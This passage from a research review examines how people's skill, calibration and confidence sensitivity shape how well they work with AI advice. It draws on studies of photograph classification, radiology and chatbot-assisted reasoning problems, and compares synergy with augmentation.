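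Less confident people were at a greater disadvantage on photographs the AI got wrong, and more confident people on photographs it got right. This suggests that confidence affects how often people follow the AI overall more than how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If so, knowing their own ability would help people follow the AI at about the right rate. Someone much less accurate than the AI should follow it nearly always, but has to realise that they are less accurate.

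This gives some support to a modified version of the conjecture, in which able people use AI better because they judge their own accuracy better. Caplin and colleagues found that the least able participants were also among the least calibrated. Part of that link follows from the definition of calibration, however, because almost 80% of participants were overconfident, and when two overconfident people are equally sure of themselves, the less accurate one is worse calibrated.

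Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI narrowed the gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9, and that the gap would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The 2.3 estimate assumes that training people to be calibrated would have the same effect as already being calibrated. They did not vary calibration experimentally, and people who know their own ability may also differ in other ways, such as how much care they take.

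### Confidence in single answers

To rely on an AI selectively, people need some sense of which of their own answers are wrong. Caplin and colleagues describe an experiment by Tejeda and others (2022) in which people classified blurred photographs with the help of an AI's recommendations. Tejeda's team inferred from a statistical model of the answers that people were more likely to accept a recommendation when they were unsure and the AI was highly confident.

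That strategy works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and how closely it does varies from person to person. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers measured how much this matters. They used data from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in which 145 people each classified about 200 noisy images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They paired people with each of 20 versions of image-recognition networks. For each image, a fixed rule chose the answer of whichever party, human or AI, was more often right at the confidence it had expressed.

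Human-AI pairs did better when the person's confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. A less accurate person whose confidence is informative can therefore be a better partner for the same network than a more accurate person whose confidence is not.

Being good at a task and knowing when one is right therefore contribute separately to a joint gain. The conjecture assumes that people who are better at the task also know better when they are right. Li and Steyvers' result does not show whether this is true, or how people would use their own confidence, because the rule determined every choice.

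### Working with an AI as a separate ability

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to estimate directly how good each person is at working with an AI. Their 667 participants solved reasoning problems with and without help from a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form:

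log odds of a correct answer = person's ability − question's difficulty

Riedl and Weidmann modelled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that these abilities are distinct. The difference in predictive fit was 50.9 in favour of separate abilities, about five times its standard error.

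The two abilities may still be related, since a statistical model can separate even closely correlated abilities if they differ enough. People who were better at the problems alone scored highest with the AI, although weaker people improved more, as in the experiment with photographs.

People with stronger theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and think, did better when working with the AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these people are better at working out what the AI does and does not know, and at adapting what they write to it. If so, a reasoning test taken alone would not measure part of what makes someone a good user of AI, and neither would relative accuracy.

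Most of what Riedl and Weidmann call synergy is what this report calls augmentation. People scored 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than alone and 23 points higher with Llama, but these figures do not show whether people working with a chatbot outperformed the chatbot alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* offers some evidence that they sometimes did, because users also improved on problems that neither they nor the AI solved alone. However, a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so it might solve some of these problems on a second try.

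A classifier gives the same answer about an X-ray whoever is looking at it, but a chatbot's answer depends on the question, so its accuracy alone is not a fixed benchmark that every user shares. Riedl and Weidmann found that even momentary changes in a person's perspective-taking affected the quality of the AI's replies. A skilled user may therefore gain by getting better advice rather than by judging better when to follow it.

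### Learning during an experiment

These studies treat how a person uses AI as fixed throughout the experiment, but it may change with experience. Yu and colleagues could not check for this because they had randomised the order of the conditions, and Caplin and colleagues gave participants no feedback to learn from.

Berger and colleagues looked for learning in three published datasets that record each participant's answers in order. They report that it was detectable and that allowing for it gives a less pessimistic picture of how people and AI perform together. With only three datasets, it is hard to know how general this is. If people do learn during an experiment, how selectively they come to rely on the AI may depend on their skill and on the information they receive, such as whether their last answer was correct. Even a skilled person has little basis for judging when to rely on the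 AI if they never learn whether it was right.

### Whether individuals follow the pattern across studies

Across studies, synergy is higher and augmentation lower where people are more accurate relative to the AI. Within a study, everyone usually works with the same AI, so differences in synergy among participants who are less accurate than the AI equal the differences in their scores with it. Radiologists and participants judging photographs who did better alone also did better with the AI. Among them, synergy was higher for people who were more accurate alone, as it is across studies.

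Caplin and colleagues' regression suggests that participants who are one point more accurate alone are roughly 0.6 points more accurate with the AI. Among participants less accurate than the AI, synergy therefore rises by about 0.6 points for each point of relative accuracy, while augmentation falls by about 0.4.

For people more accurate than the AI, synergy and augmentation are the same quantity, so synergy should fall by 0.4 points for each additional point of their own accuracy. This is the opposite of the pattern across studies. People as accurate as the AI would have the highest synergy, about 2 points, as the theory of closeness predicts. However, only about 6% of people were more accurate than this AI, so the part of the line above the AI's level is mostly extrapolation.

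The effect of ability on augmentation also varies by task. Weaker people gained more on the photographs and the reasoning problems, but Yu and colleagues could not detect an effect of ability among radiologists. The radiologists had no average gain for their skill to increase or reduce. Their ability was also measured on fewer items, with 30 unaided cases for most of them, compared with 80 photographs per person in Caplin and colleagues' study.

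These results do not establish that more skilled people are better at telling useful corrections from harmful ones. The photograph results fit a model in which skill does not affect the share of useful or harmful corrections a person accepts, and the radiology results are too imprecise to show whether more skilled participants use the AI better. There is also least evidence on people who outperform the AI, the case in which Vaccaro and colleagues found joint gains. The AI outperformed most participants in both experiments, and Caplin and colleagues made their task difficult enough to ensure this.

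Agarwal and colleagues have already collected some of the data needed for a more direct test. In two of their three designs, 68 radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI. A researcher could use some of the patients to rank the radiologists by skill, and the remaining patients to measure how far each radiologist moved towards the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Sixty-eight people may be too few to detect a modest relation between skill and these shifts, and most of them would again be less accurate than the AI.
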